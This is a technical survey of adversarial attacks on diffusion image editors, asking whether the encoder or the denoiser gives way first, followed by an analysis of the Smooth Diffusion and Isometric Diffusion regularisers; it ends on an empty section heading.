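When an altered photograph ruins an edit, the encoder may have turned the photograph into the wrong code, or the denoiser may have mishandled a code that was nearly right. To find out which, researchers attack the two components separately and compare the damage.

### Attacking the parts separately

A latent diffusion editor allows three experiments:

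- Attack the encoder. Choose a pixel perturbation only for its effect on the code $\mathcal E(x+\delta)$, as PhotoGuard's encoder version does, then run the editor as usual.
- Attack the denoiser. Encode the clean photograph, then change the code $z$ directly so as to raise the denoiser's error.
- Attack the whole pipeline. Perturb the pixels, and compute the gradient of the damage through the encoder and the denoiser together.

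Many papers describe an attack as aimed at the denoiser when it belongs to the third kind. AdvDM, for instance, perturbs pixels to raise the denoiser's training loss $L$. By the chain rule its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=J_{\mathcal E}^{\top}\,\nabla_z L ,$$

where $J_{\mathcal E}$ is the encoder's Jacobian. If the encoder has a high gain in some direction, the attack will use it, whatever loss it is raising. Only a direct change to $z$ isolates the denoiser.

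The direct attack on the latent code needs a limit comparable with the limit on pixels, but using the same number for both doesn't make them comparable. A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 entries and Stable Diffusion's code for it has 16,384, so with the same limit per entry, the pixel perturbation can be $\sqrt{48}\approx6.9$ times as long. The units of the code are also arbitrary, so researchers first rescale pixels and codes to a common range.

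A looser limit is the size of the latent change that a pixel attack causes. At that limit, the direct attacker could copy the code that the encoder attack produced and get the same ruined picture. A harmful code is therefore within reach, so if a direct attack fails, either the search missed it or the experimenter is testing only whether the denoiser faithfully reproduces whatever code it receives.

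### Evidence that the encoder gives way first

The main evidence that these attacks exploit the encoder comes from Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*. They ran AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard's encoder attack on anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits, taking 100 steps of 1/255 with a limit of 16/255 per pixel value. On a common scale, the largest change in the latent code was up to about ten times the largest change in the pixels. When they decoded the altered codes without running the denoiser, the pictures already had the blur, garish colour or imposed pattern that appeared in the finished edits.

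Xue and colleagues then attacked the code directly, with a limit of 0.5 per entry, about eight times the pixel limit. The denoiser's noise estimates remained reasonable. In further tests with limits of up to 256, where the pixel limit is 16, the edits still resembled the picture decoded from the attacked code. The denoiser therefore cleaned up the code it was given, even when an encoder attack had supplied the code of a wrong picture. They present this evidence as sample images, without a table measuring the damage.

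Their measurements of a cheaper attack are easier to weigh. The gradient that AdvDM follows has three factors:

$$\nabla_x L=\mathbb E\big[\,w_t\,J_{\mathcal E}^{\top}\,J_{\mathrm{den}}^{\top}\,r_t\,\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the error in the noise estimate at step $t$, $w_t$ is a weight for that noise level, and $J_{\mathrm{den}}$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, which takes the most memory and time to handle. Xue and colleagues left the Jacobian out, which cut memory use from about 16 gigabytes to 8 and the time per image from about 65 seconds to 30. Over three editing strengths, the FID of the edits was 252 to 297 with the full gradient and 243 to 299 without the Jacobian, compared with 62 to 84 for unaltered pictures. The error term still depends on the denoiser's output, but the attack evidently doesn't need information about how the denoiser responds to small changes.

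When Xue and colleagues reversed AdvDM's objective, so that the perturbation made the noise estimates *more* accurate, the edits still came out badly blurred, with an FID of 199 to 221. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AdvDM works by confusing the denoiser. Xue and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss pulls a picture towards an average of the training images. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which ignores the denoiser's loss, gave the worst FID of the three original attacks at two of the three edit strengths. At the lightest strength it came second to Mist, with an FID of 342 against 347. The difference between the encoder attack and AdvDM is less clear on LPIPS, which puts AdvDM ahead at the stronger edits.

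### A study that ranks the denoiser as weaker

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. For each module $m$ inside the editor, it looked for a pixel perturbation that pushes the module's output away from its value on the clean photograph:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\ \|f^{m}(x+\delta,p)-f^{m}(x,p)\|_2 ,$$

where $p$ is the prompt. The limit was 0.1 per pixel value, and each attack took 15 steps of 0.01. The test set for whole-image editing paired 100 photographs with five prompts each.

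Attacking the denoiser's residual blocks, the convolutional layers that do much of its image processing, did the most damage to Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reduced the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 34.7 to 29.9. Attacking the encoder reduced the score only to 33.8, and random noise reduced it to 34.2. Attacking the cross-attention layers had almost no effect (34.5), presumably because the prompt dominates there.

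All these perturbations are made to the pixels, so the attack on the residual blocks also passes through the encoder and can exploit its high gain. The experiment ranks objectives for an attacker who alters photographs, but it does not show how the denoiser would respond to a slightly altered latent code, which Xue and colleagues tested.

The encoder attack's poor result still needs explaining, since in the PhotoGuard experiments a perturbation aimed at the encoder did much more damage than random noise. The amount of noise the editor adds may be the reason. Xue and colleagues used editing strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, which add noise up to 20% or 30% of the full schedule. Here the strength was 0.7. With Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the editor multiplies the code by about 0.77 at strength 0.3 but by only about 0.29 at 0.7, where noise makes up most of the result. An attack on the encoder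 maximises the change in the code, whether or not that change will survive the noise. An attack on the denoiser's features is computed after the noise is added, so it favours changes that do survive.

Some editors also give the denoiser a noise-free code of the photograph at every step. InstructPix2Pix, which edits according to written instructions, works this way, and so do Stable Diffusion's inpainting models. If noise explains the weak encoder attack, the attack should do better on these models. The structural similarity between each edit and the edit of the unaltered photograph fits this prediction (lower means more damage):

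| Editing model | Random noise | Attack on the encoder | Attack on the residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, whole image | 0.198 | 0.226 | 0.076 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, whole image | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.111 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.153 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, inpainting | 0.316 | 0.255 | 0.219 |

The encoder attack beats random noise only on the two models that receive a noise-free code, and on InstructPix2Pix it also beats the attack on the residual blocks. The pattern is less clear on other measures. By FID, the encoder and residual-block attacks do nearly equal damage to Stable Diffusion 2.1 (218 and 217), and both do more than random noise (203). A proper test would vary the editing strength on one model while holding everything else fixed.

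### Models with no encoder, and fine-tuning on altered codes

Some diffusion models denoise pixels directly and have no encoder to attack. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tested three of these and three latent models, using PGD to raise each denoiser's training loss and then editing the perturbed images with the same model. With perturbations limited to 16/255, FID rose by 181 for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and by 89 for DiT, a latent model with a transformer denoiser instead of a U-Net. It rose by 1 or 2 for the three pixel-space models. An attack through the entire editing process and a targeted attack on the noise estimates also failed on pixel-space models.

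The gap is wide, but structural similarity also fell for two pixel-space models at the same limit, by 0.09 for Guided Diffusion and by 0.08 for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF. The DeepFloyd test was also lenient, because that stage enlarges a 64-by-64 picture to 256 by 256 and Xue and Chen perturbed only the larger picture, so the model still had a clean small copy to work from. The six models differ in training data and resolution as well as in whether they have an encoder.

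Fine-tuning makes it possible to test which component an attack exploits using a single latent model. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a handful of photographs so that it can draw a particular person or object. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) took an existing attack on DreamBooth that alternates between perturbing the photographs and training a stand-in model on the result. They ran two versions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, one perturbing pixels and the other perturbing the latent codes. In the second version, they fed the altered codes straight into the fine-tuning, bypassing the encoder.

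The pixel attack badly distorted the fine-tuned model's pictures. When the codes were altered directly, the model's pictures changed somewhat in style but looked much like the pictures decoded from those codes. Training or freezing the text encoder made no significant difference. However, changes to the codes were limited to 16/255, the same as for pixels, and pixel attacks can move the code by up to ten times as much. Taken alone, the comparison shows that the encoder amplifies perturbations, but it is weaker evidence of how the denoiser would handle a code change as large as pixel attacks can cause. Xue and colleagues did allow larger latent changes, but did not fine-tune the model on the results.

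### Why a denoiser might resist

Xue and Chen attribute the resistance to the fresh random noise that the editor mixes into the picture. The denoiser is trained to handle noise at every level, so a small added perturbation should have little effect on it. But the perturbation can still be easy to detect under the noise if its pattern is known. For example, suppose a 256-by-256 colour image has pixel values from −1 to 1, and a perturbation moves every value by 0.125, which is 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the noise level where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the perturbation and the noise are scaled down equally, so each entry of the perturbation is an eighth of the noise's standard deviation. Over the whole image, though, the perturbation has a length of $0.125\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx55$, while the noise has a typical component of about 1 in that direction.

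So the denoiser must be ignoring a perturbation that is plainly present, and its training gives a reason. As the previous section showed, an ideal denoiser's Jacobian is proportional to the posterior covariance, so the denoiser responds only along directions in which the plausible clean images differ from one another. A perturbation that looks like noise lies mostly outside those directions. One that lies along them changes one plausible picture into another, which is harder to hide from a viewer. The encoder learns to compress clean images and gets no comparable training in what to ignore.

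The attacker also has to fix the perturbation before the editor's noise is drawn. Each PGD step in AdvDM uses random noise and a random time step, so the gradients may point in different directions from one step to the next. Xue and colleagues describe the gradients through the denoiser as weak and unstable. This explains why AdvDM is less effective against the denoiser, but the random time steps are a design choice in AdvDM. An editor follows a fixed sequence of time steps, which an attacker could target.

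Yang and colleagues looked for another explanation in the network's activations. They attacked a pixel-space model on 200 images, using PGD with a limit of 16/255 and time steps up to 100, and compared the activations for clean and attacked images. The U-Net has 18 blocks on the way down, one in the middle and 18 on the way up. The mean squared difference stayed small on the way down and in the middle, rose sharply about halfway up, and shrank again towards the output. Yang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation's effect builds up from block to block until the skip connections, which bring in barely altered features from the early blocks, dilute it.

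The measurement doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. If one block's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same relative change produces a squared difference a hundred times as large, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. Part of the peak could therefore come from larger activations in those blocks. The experiment also doesn't include a network without skip connections for comparison.

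### Whether the attacks were merely weak

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradients don't lead to effective perturbations. Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, give reason to suspect the gradients. They point out that AdvDM attacks the denoiser's loss at randomly chosen time steps rather than the editor it is meant to disrupt, so the attacker has to hope that the perturbation will transfer to the complete editing process. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the denoiser at each time step as a separate *surrogate*, a model that stands in for the real target, and ask which surrogates produce perturbations that transfer best.

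Their answer is the smooth ones, in a sense that differs from low gain of the denoiser itself. A loss is *$\beta$-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ raises the surrogate's loss from $L(x)$ to at least some threshold $L_1$. Smoothness limits how much of that rise can come from curvature:

$$L_1\le L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

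Rearranging gives the least distance that $\delta$ must cover in the direction of the gradient:

$$\frac{\nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta}{\|\nabla L(x)\|}\ \ge\ \frac{L_1-L(x)-\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla L(x)\|}.$$

If $\beta$ and the gradient are small, a successful perturbation must point in nearly the same direction as the surrogate's gradient, so it will also raise the loss of any target with a similar gradient. With a rougher surrogate, it could succeed by exploiting a local bump in the loss that the target does not share. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer that contains $\beta$. They measured only the size of the gradient, because computing second derivatives for such large models takes too much computation. This is an imperfect substitute, since a steep linear loss has a large gradient but $\beta=0$.

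In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 the gradient shrinks as the noise level rises. Chen and colleagues accordingly restricted AdvDM to time steps between 800 and 900, out of 1000. On whole-image edits by Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID was:

| Attack | Steps | FID of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 164 |
| AdvDM, all time steps | 40 | 167 |
| AdvDM, all time steps | 1000 | 174 |
| AdvDM, time steps 800 to 900 | 40 | 203 |
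| AdvDM, time steps 800 to 900 | 500 | 244 |

In the same tests, a version of Mist that attacks only the encoder reached 182, as did an attack through the whole editing process. Ordinary AdvDM looked almost harmless beside the encoder attack, but changing its time steps made it the stronger of the two. AdvDM with restricted time steps still enters through the pixels, so its success does not prove that the denoiser is fragile. But it makes a failed attack on the denoiser's loss much weaker evidence of robustness, particularly if the attacker sampled all time steps equally.

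Strangely, Stable Diffusion 2.1 was harmed more by perturbations computed on version 1.4 than by those computed on itself. Restricted AdvDM perturbations from version 1.4 raised the FID of its edits from 196 to 252, while its own raised it to only 202. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Perturbations computed on version 1.5 reduced the CLIP score of version 1.4's edits to 29.7, while those computed on version 1.4 itself reduced it only to 30.9. An attacker with full access to a model could also use perturbations computed on another model, so if those do more damage, the attack computed on the model itself has not found the worst case.

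Smoothness does not explain all of these results. In version 2.1, the gradients are large at all time steps, and restricting AdvDM in that version brought no improvement. The advantage of high noise levels also reversed for *textual inversion*, a method that teaches a model a new concept by learning a vector for a made-up word. Chen and colleagues note that textual inversion trains on the altered pictures, which makes the perturbation a form of data poisoning. They cite earlier work suggesting that high noise levels govern an image's broad structure, which small pixel changes hardly affect.

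If the finding extends from time steps to whole models, training a model to be smooth would make it more useful for attacking other models. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because they compared time steps within models that were already trained.

The choice of objective matters for pixel-space models too. Yang and colleagues aimed perturbations at a pixel-space purification model, adding terms to the objective that disturb fine detail and blur the distinction between time steps. After a model was fine-tuned on the purified celebrity portraits, its pictures had an FID of 81, compared with 69 for perturbations that only raised the training loss. The difference is modest, but it shows that raising the training loss alone does not do the most damage possible.

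### Transformers and flow matching

Many newer image editors replace the U-Net with a transformer and train it by flow matching, but they keep an encoder. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked several of these editors using only the encoder's gradients. They measured LPIPS between the edit of the protected photograph and the edit of the original. On FLUX.2-klein, one version of their attack gave values of 0.47 to 0.52 when the editor shrank the photograph by a factor of up to six, and 0.38 at a factor of eight. An attack that never uses the denoiser can therefore disrupt a flow-matching transformer. *DiT* had already shown the same vulnerability in a transformer trained by ordinary diffusion.

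The size of the change in the code nonetheless predicted the damage imperfectly. Guo, Lin and colleagues added noise of different spatial frequencies to eight photographs. The code changed most at about a fifth of the image grid's highest frequency, but the edits changed most at the lowest frequencies, which correspond to broad patches of light and colour. The rest of the editor evidently filters what the encoder passes on, so an encoder attack that only maximises the change in the code may waste part of its perturbation budget.

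*BlurGuard* (2025) also computed protective perturbations, limited to 16/255, against two flow-matching transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and reports that its method beat earlier protections on nearly all measures. Neither study compares this with a direct attack on the code. The encoder's weakness thus carries over to the newer editors, but their denoisers have yet to be tested against attacks that bypass the encoder.

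## Training for a smooth or isometric map from noise to image

Most of the attacks described so far perturb the pixels of a photograph, but the best-known attempts to make diffusion models smoother focus on the starting noise. Smooth Diffusion (Guo et al., December 2023) and Isometric Diffusion (Hahm et al., 2024) each add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven gain. Both methods are meant to help people edit pictures, by providing gradual transitions between two noise vectors, more faithful inversion of photographs, and edits that leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Neither paper tests its model against an adversarial perturbation, even in the appendices, so any argument that these methods protect against attacks has to be based on how the losses change the gain.

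### Path length regularisation

The idea comes from StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2019. Its *path length regulariser* adds the following term to the loss of a generator $f$ with Jacobian $J$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pl}}=\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\big(\|J^{\top}y\|-a\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a random latent vector, $y$ is random noise with the same dimensions as an image, and $a$ is a running average of $\|J^{\top}y\|$ over recent training batches. Backpropagation gives $J^{\top}y$ without computing $J$, because $J^{\top}y$ is the gradient of $f(x)\cdot y$ with respect to $x$. The loss is close to its minimum when the generator stretches all directions equally at every latent vector, because $\|J^{\top}y\|$ then hardly varies between draws, and it rises when some directions or regions respond more than others.

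In a GAN, $f$ can be the whole generator, but in a diffusion model it would be a chain of perhaps 50 passes through the denoiser. Hahm and colleagues say that regularising this chain directly is intractable. Ordinary diffusion training doesn't run the chain, since each iteration trains the denoiser at one random noise level. Both papers therefore regularise single steps and rely on the effect carrying over to the complete sampler.

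### Smooth Diffusion

Guo and colleagues start from the goal that a change of fixed size in the noise should change the picture by a fixed amount, whatever the noise and whatever the direction:

$$\|\Delta\hat x_0\|=C\,\|\Delta\epsilon\| .$$

With a non-zero constant $C$, this describes a scaled isometry from noise to image. The version for a single step follows from the noising formula. A change $\Delta\epsilon$ in the noise changes $x_t$ by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Delta\epsilon$, so the goal becomes

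$$\|\Delta\hat x_0\|=C\,\|\Delta x_t\|=C\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\Delta\epsilon\| ,$$

where $\hat x_0$ is now the denoiser's estimate from $x_t$. The argument for the substitution is that if the estimate changes smoothly at every step, the complete sampler only accumulates smooth changes. To train towards this goal, they adapt the path length regulariser:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\|J_\epsilon^{\top}u\|-a\big)^2\Big],\qquad J_\epsilon=\frac{\partial\hat x_0}{\partial\epsilon}.$$

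The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and $a$ is again a running average. Training minimises the ordinary denoising loss plus $\lambda\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}$.

This loss does not quite match the stated goal. By the chain rule, $J_\epsilon$ is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the Jacobian with respect to $x_t$. If the loss reached zero at every noise level, the denoiser's gain would be $a/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, which is ten times as large at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ as near pure noise. The paper's proof that the loss matches the goal treats as constant a scaling factor that must vary with $t$. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ instead of multiplying would give the same gain at every level. The published loss still encourages evenness across directions at each step.

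Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8. They adapted the denoiser and left the encoder, decoder and text encoder unchanged. Training ran for 30,000 iterations with a batch size of 96 on 625,000 captioned pictures that an aesthetic-scoring model had rated highly. The table gives their main result and their tests of other settings.

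| Version | ISTD | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38.63 | 12.70 | 31.46 |
| LoRA, $\lambda=0.1$ | 24.23 | 12.15 | 31.56 |
| LoRA, $\lambda=1$ (default) | 16.54 | 12.10 | 31.54 |
| LoRA, $\lambda=10$ | 11.51 | 17.44 | 31.41 |
| All denoiser weights trained | 11.52 | 27.27 | 28.86 |

At the default weight, ISTD fell by 57% and image quality did not get worse. FID improved slightly, but this may be due to further training on attractive pictures rather than to smoothness, since FID had already fallen to 12.15 at a tenth of the default weight and the table has no row for fine-tuning on the same pictures with $\lambda=0$. Without that row, it is also unclear how much of the drop in ISTD comes from the regulariser, though ISTD fell steadily as the weight rose, which suggests that much of it does. Changing the rank of the correction between 4 and 16 made little difference.

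The inversion test used 500 photographs. With plain DDIM inversion, the mean squared reconstruction error was 0.1756 for Stable Diffusion and 0.1086 for Smooth Diffusion, and LPIPS fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Smoothing helped little with *null-text inversion*, which adjusts the empty prompt's text embedding at every step until the sampler retraces the inverted path. With this method, the error was 0.0156 for Stable Diffusion and 0.0153 for Smooth Diffusion, close to the 0.0148 error from passing the photographs through the encoder and decoder alone. Changing the inversion method therefore improves reconstruction far more than retraining the model does.

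The evidence on editing consists of example pictures. Guo and colleagues inverted a photograph and switched to a new prompt partway through sampling. Stable Diffusion changed details such as the style of a cake or someone's haircut along with the requested item, while the smoothed model kept more of the original. They chose the switching point separately for different images, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does. The trained correction also made transitions smoother in two community models with the same architecture as Stable Diffusion, but Guo and colleagues don't guarantee this for other models.

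### Isometric Diffusion

Hahm and colleagues wanted distances in noise space to reflect differences in meaning, so they regularised only the first half of the denoiser, which maps the noisy image to the bottleneck features.

They also took account of the fact that noise vectors almost all have nearly the same length. The method treats them as points on a sphere of that radius, $r$, and considers only movements along its surface. To do calculus on the sphere, they use *stereographic coordinates*, which come from drawing a straight line from the north pole through each point to a flat plane:

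$$z=\frac{r}{r-x_n}(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}),\qquad G_s(z)=\frac{4r^4}{(\|z\|^2+r^2)^2}\,I .$$

The matrix $G_s$ converts distances in the plane into distances on the sphere. Other coordinates would describe the same sphere, but in these $G_s$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the conversion takes only one multiplication. (The paper's projection formula omits a leading factor of $r$ that its formula for $G_s$ requires.)

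With $J$ for the Jacobian from $z$ to the bottleneck features, the eigenvalues of $R=J^{\top}J\,G_s^{-1}$ are the squared gains for movements along the sphere. The loss compares the sum of their squares with the square of their sum:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{iso}}=\frac{\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{Tr}(R^2)]}{\big(\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{Tr}(R)]\big)^2}.$$

For a given total of the squared gains, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, across directions and across inputs. The formula comes from earlier work on autoencoders, as *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (2025) also notes. A perfect score is impossible in this setting because the bottleneck holds 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as the noisy image, so at least five in six directions have zero gain at any input. The best possible network would have equal gain in 32,768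 directions and zero gain in the rest.

Computing the full Jacobian took 203 seconds on an A100 graphics processor and about 24 gigabytes of memory. The *stochastic trace estimator* avoids this. For a random vector $v$ with independent standard Gaussian entries,

$$\mathrm{Tr}(R)=\mathbb E\,[v^{\top}Rv],\qquad \mathrm{Tr}(R^2)=\mathbb E\,\|Rv\|^2 ,$$

so a few products of the Jacobian with random vectors are enough. One such product took 0.6 seconds and the loss needs three. In a small experiment that flattened an ordinary sphere onto a plane, training with estimated traces converged to about the same result as training with exact ones.

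The sphere describes lightly noised images poorly because the picture is still visible in them. By default, the loss is therefore applied only to the noisier half of the time steps, with a weight of $10^{-4}$. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, stopped at the lowest FID, and report that training from scratch gave almost identical results. Each cell of the table shows the value before and after regularisation. DDPM is the pixel-space model of Ho and colleagues, and LDM is an unconditional latent diffusion model.

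| Data and model | FID | PPL | Mean condition number | Variance of the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 10.19 → 10.50 | 126 → 101 | 155 → 107 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Churches, DDPM | 10.56 → 12.10 | 2028 → 1559 | 375 → 217 | 1.92 → 1.37 |
| Bedrooms, DDPM | 11.95 → 12.02 | 4515 → 3809 | 320 → 186 | 1.69 → 1.12 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, DDPM | 15.89 → 16.18 | 648 → 455 | 497 → 180 | 1.42 → 0.85 |
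| CelebA-HQ faces, LDM | 10.79 → 11.46 | 439 → 397 | 322 → 198 | 1.04 → 0.54 |

The pixel-space face model had the best result. Its PPL fell by 30%, and since PPL behaves like an average squared gain, the typical gain fell by about 16%. Linear separability, for which 1 is perfect, improved from 1.91 to 1.51. However, a condition number of 180 is still far from an isometry. The latent model's PPL fell by only 10%. On churches, FID rose by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the variance of the metric rose, which means the gains became more even at each image but less consistent across images.

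The loss in image quality is also less certain than the table suggests. Hahm and colleagues' conference poster shows a version of the same table in which FID rises from 10.27 to 12.50 on CIFAR-10, from 10.56 to 13.01 on churches and from 9.49 to 11.95 on bedrooms. In the published paper, 11.95 is the bedroom model's score *before* regularisation. Smoothing the bedroom model raised its FID by either almost nothing or about 2.5 points, depending on which table is right.

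Hahm and colleagues reply to concerns about FID with a thought experiment. A generator that divides the noise space into regions and outputs one training picture for each would have an excellent FID. But it would be useless for editing, because moving through the noise would have no effect until it crossed a border and the output switched to another picture. So a low FID doesn't imply a usable noise space, and they suggest that users set the weight according to whether they need a low FID or a usable noise space. This is a fair point about editing, but it doesn't help someone who also wants to keep image quality.

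They also compared their loss with the path length regulariser and tried other settings, all on the pixel-space face model:

| Loss | Metric | Time steps | Weight | FID | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 15.89 | 648 |
| Path length | Flat | – | – | 20.04 | 552 |
| Isometry | Flat | Noisier half | $10^{-4}$ | 16.60 | 619 |
| Isometry | Flat | Noisier half | $10^{-3}$ | 30.28 | 441 |
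| Isometry | Flat | All | $10^{-4}$ | 24.07 | 447 |
| Isometry | Sphere | Noisier half | $10^{-4}$ | 16.18 | 455 |

In this test the isometry loss on the sphere beat the path length regulariser on both measures. But the regulariser was tested at only one setting, and a different weight might have done better. It came closer to the isometry loss at inversion. On another model of faces, the reconstruction error was 0.00862 without regularisation, 0.00667 with the path length regulariser and 0.00599 with the isometry loss, so the regulariser achieved about three quarters of the isometry loss's improvement. However, it left LPIPS at 0.52, while the isometry loss reduced it to 0.44.

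PPL was 455 with the spherical metric and 619 with the flat one, which is puzzling because the choice of metric should make little difference. Substituting the coordinates into the formula for $G_s$ gives $(1-x_n/r)^2\,I$, where $x_n$ is a single noise entry of typical size 1 and $r$ is about 443. The factor multiplying $I$ is therefore within about half a percent of 1 for most noise vectors, and the isometry loss ignores constant factors. Something else may have differed between the two runs, or results may vary widely from run to run. The paper gives no figures for repeated runs that would settle this.

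### Why neither loss puts a limit on the gain

The table uses the map with 10,000 inputs from earlier sections to show what each loss detects. The first loss is Smooth Diffusion's, for a single input and without the noise-level factor. The isometry loss is multiplied by 10,000 so that a perfectly even map scores 1.

| Gains of the map | Smooth Diffusion's loss | Isometry loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every direction | 0 | 1 |
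| 10 in one direction, 1 in the others | 0.00005 | 1.96 |
| 100 in one direction, 1 in the others | 0.17 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 in every direction | 0 | 1 |

The last map is by far the most sensitive, yet it minimizes both losses. Multiplying a map by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator of the isometry loss by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Smooth Diffusion's loss measures departures from a running average, which rises with the gain.

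The two losses differ on uneven maps. If one direction out of 10,000 has a gain of 10, it barely changes $\|J^{\top}u\|$, because a random vector $u$ usually has only a small component along that direction. The resulting path length penalty of 0.00005 is unlikely to affect training. By contrast, the isometry loss nearly doubles, because it adds up the fourth powers of the gains. This may be one reason it did better than the path length regulariser in the comparison on faces. An attacker looking for the most sensitive direction would find it with either loss.

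Smooth Diffusion's loss puts some downward pressure on the map's gains. If the map is uneven, doubling all its gains quadruples the penalty once the average has caught up, so training favours smaller gains. This pressure disappears as the map becomes even, whatever its gain is by then. The pressure can also go too far, because a model whose output never changes has zero loss.

One defense of these methods is that the denoising loss already fixes the overall scale. A denoiser with a thousand times the proper gain would produce absurd estimates, and one with no gain would return the same picture for every input. If the sum of the squared singular values must stay roughly constant, making them more equal lowers the largest. In the example, equalizing them this way reduces the largest from 100 to 1.41, even though the loss doesn't explicitly limit it.

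The reply is sound for Smooth Diffusion, as far as it goes, because its loss acts on the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. It works less well for Isometric Diffusion. The denoising loss does not fix the scale of the bottleneck features, since later layers can undo any rescaling. Skip connections also let changes in the noisy image affect the output without passing through the bottleneck, where the isometry loss applies. And the reported figures don't show whether the largest singular value fell. The drop in the condition number from 497 to 180 could equally mean that the largest singular value shrank by almost two thirds or that the smallest nearly tripled.

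Even if the denoiser's Jacobian is a scaled isometry at every step, the complete sampler's Jacobian need not be. Each DDIM step adds a multiple of the denoiser's estimate to a multiple of $x_t$, so the step's Jacobian is a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of the denoiser's Jacobian. If the denoiser's Jacobian is a reflection, for example, the two terms add within the mirror plane and partly cancel perpendicular to it. The resulting differences in gain can compound over many steps. If the most and least responsive directions differ by 10% in gain at each step and line up from step to step, they differ by a factor of about 117 after 50 steps. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) illustrates a related problem in a two-dimensional diffusion process. Two sequences of perturbations had the same total cost along the sampling path but acted at different times, and they changed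 the output distribution by different amounts. A penalty that treats all steps alike therefore leaves the effect on the final image uncertain.

Guidance can also make text-to-image models less smooth. At the guidance setting Guo and colleagues used for sampling, the guided noise estimate is 7.5 times the estimate with the prompt minus 6.5 times the estimate without it. If each estimate alone has a gain of at most $g$, the guided estimate can have a gain of up to $14g$. Guo and colleagues measured ISTD with guidance on, so a good part of the typical smoothness must remain, but those measurements give little information about the worst direction.

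### Inversion and the smallest singular value

Editing tools that invert a photograph run the map backwards, from image to noise. In a direction where the sampler has gain $\sigma$, the exact inverse has gain $1/\sigma$, so its worst-case gain is the reciprocal of the sampler's *smallest* singular value. If the sampler's singular values at some noise vector run from 0.05 to 20, both the sampler and its inverse can amplify a small change in their input 20-fold.

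Lowering the gain in all directions doesn't solve this. Dividing that sampler's output by 20 would reduce its worst-case gain to 1 but raise the worst-case gain of the inverse to 400. The product of the two is always the condition number, which equals 1 only for a scaled isometry. This is a reason to want even gain as well as a low maximum. Uneven gain also helps an attacker who alters a photograph before an editor inverts it, because the attacker can exploit directions in which the sampler itself hardly responds.

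Reconstruction error is a poor guide to this kind of sensitivity. Errors that inversion magnifies shrink again when the sampler runs forwards, so the image may look right even when the recovered noise is wrong. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compared several inversion methods on generated images whose true starting noise was known. ReNoise, a method that repeatedly refines its guess at each step, reconstructed the images closely but estimated the original noise less accurately than plain DDIM inversion did. It also did badly when the recovered noise was used as a starting point for interpolation, a task that smooth latent spaces are supposed to help.

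The better reconstructions in the two smoothing papers may simply come from a less sensitive denoiser. At each step, DDIM inversion reuses the noise estimate from the neighbouring point on the path, and *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. The error at each step is roughly the distance between the two points multiplied by the denoiser's sensitivity along the path. Lowering that sensitivity makes inversion more accurate, even if the full map from noise to image is no closer to an isometry.

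Changing the inversion procedure can also improve results without retraining the model. *SSI-DM* (2026) adds a little random noise to the picture before inverting it, up to about step 39 of 1000 in its DDIM experiments. On 300 bedroom pictures, the recovered noise looked much more like Gaussian noise, without the blocks and traces of the picture that ordinary inversion leaves. Interpolating between these noise vectors gave pictures with an FID close to that of ordinary generation.

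### Choosing a map, a penalty and a strength

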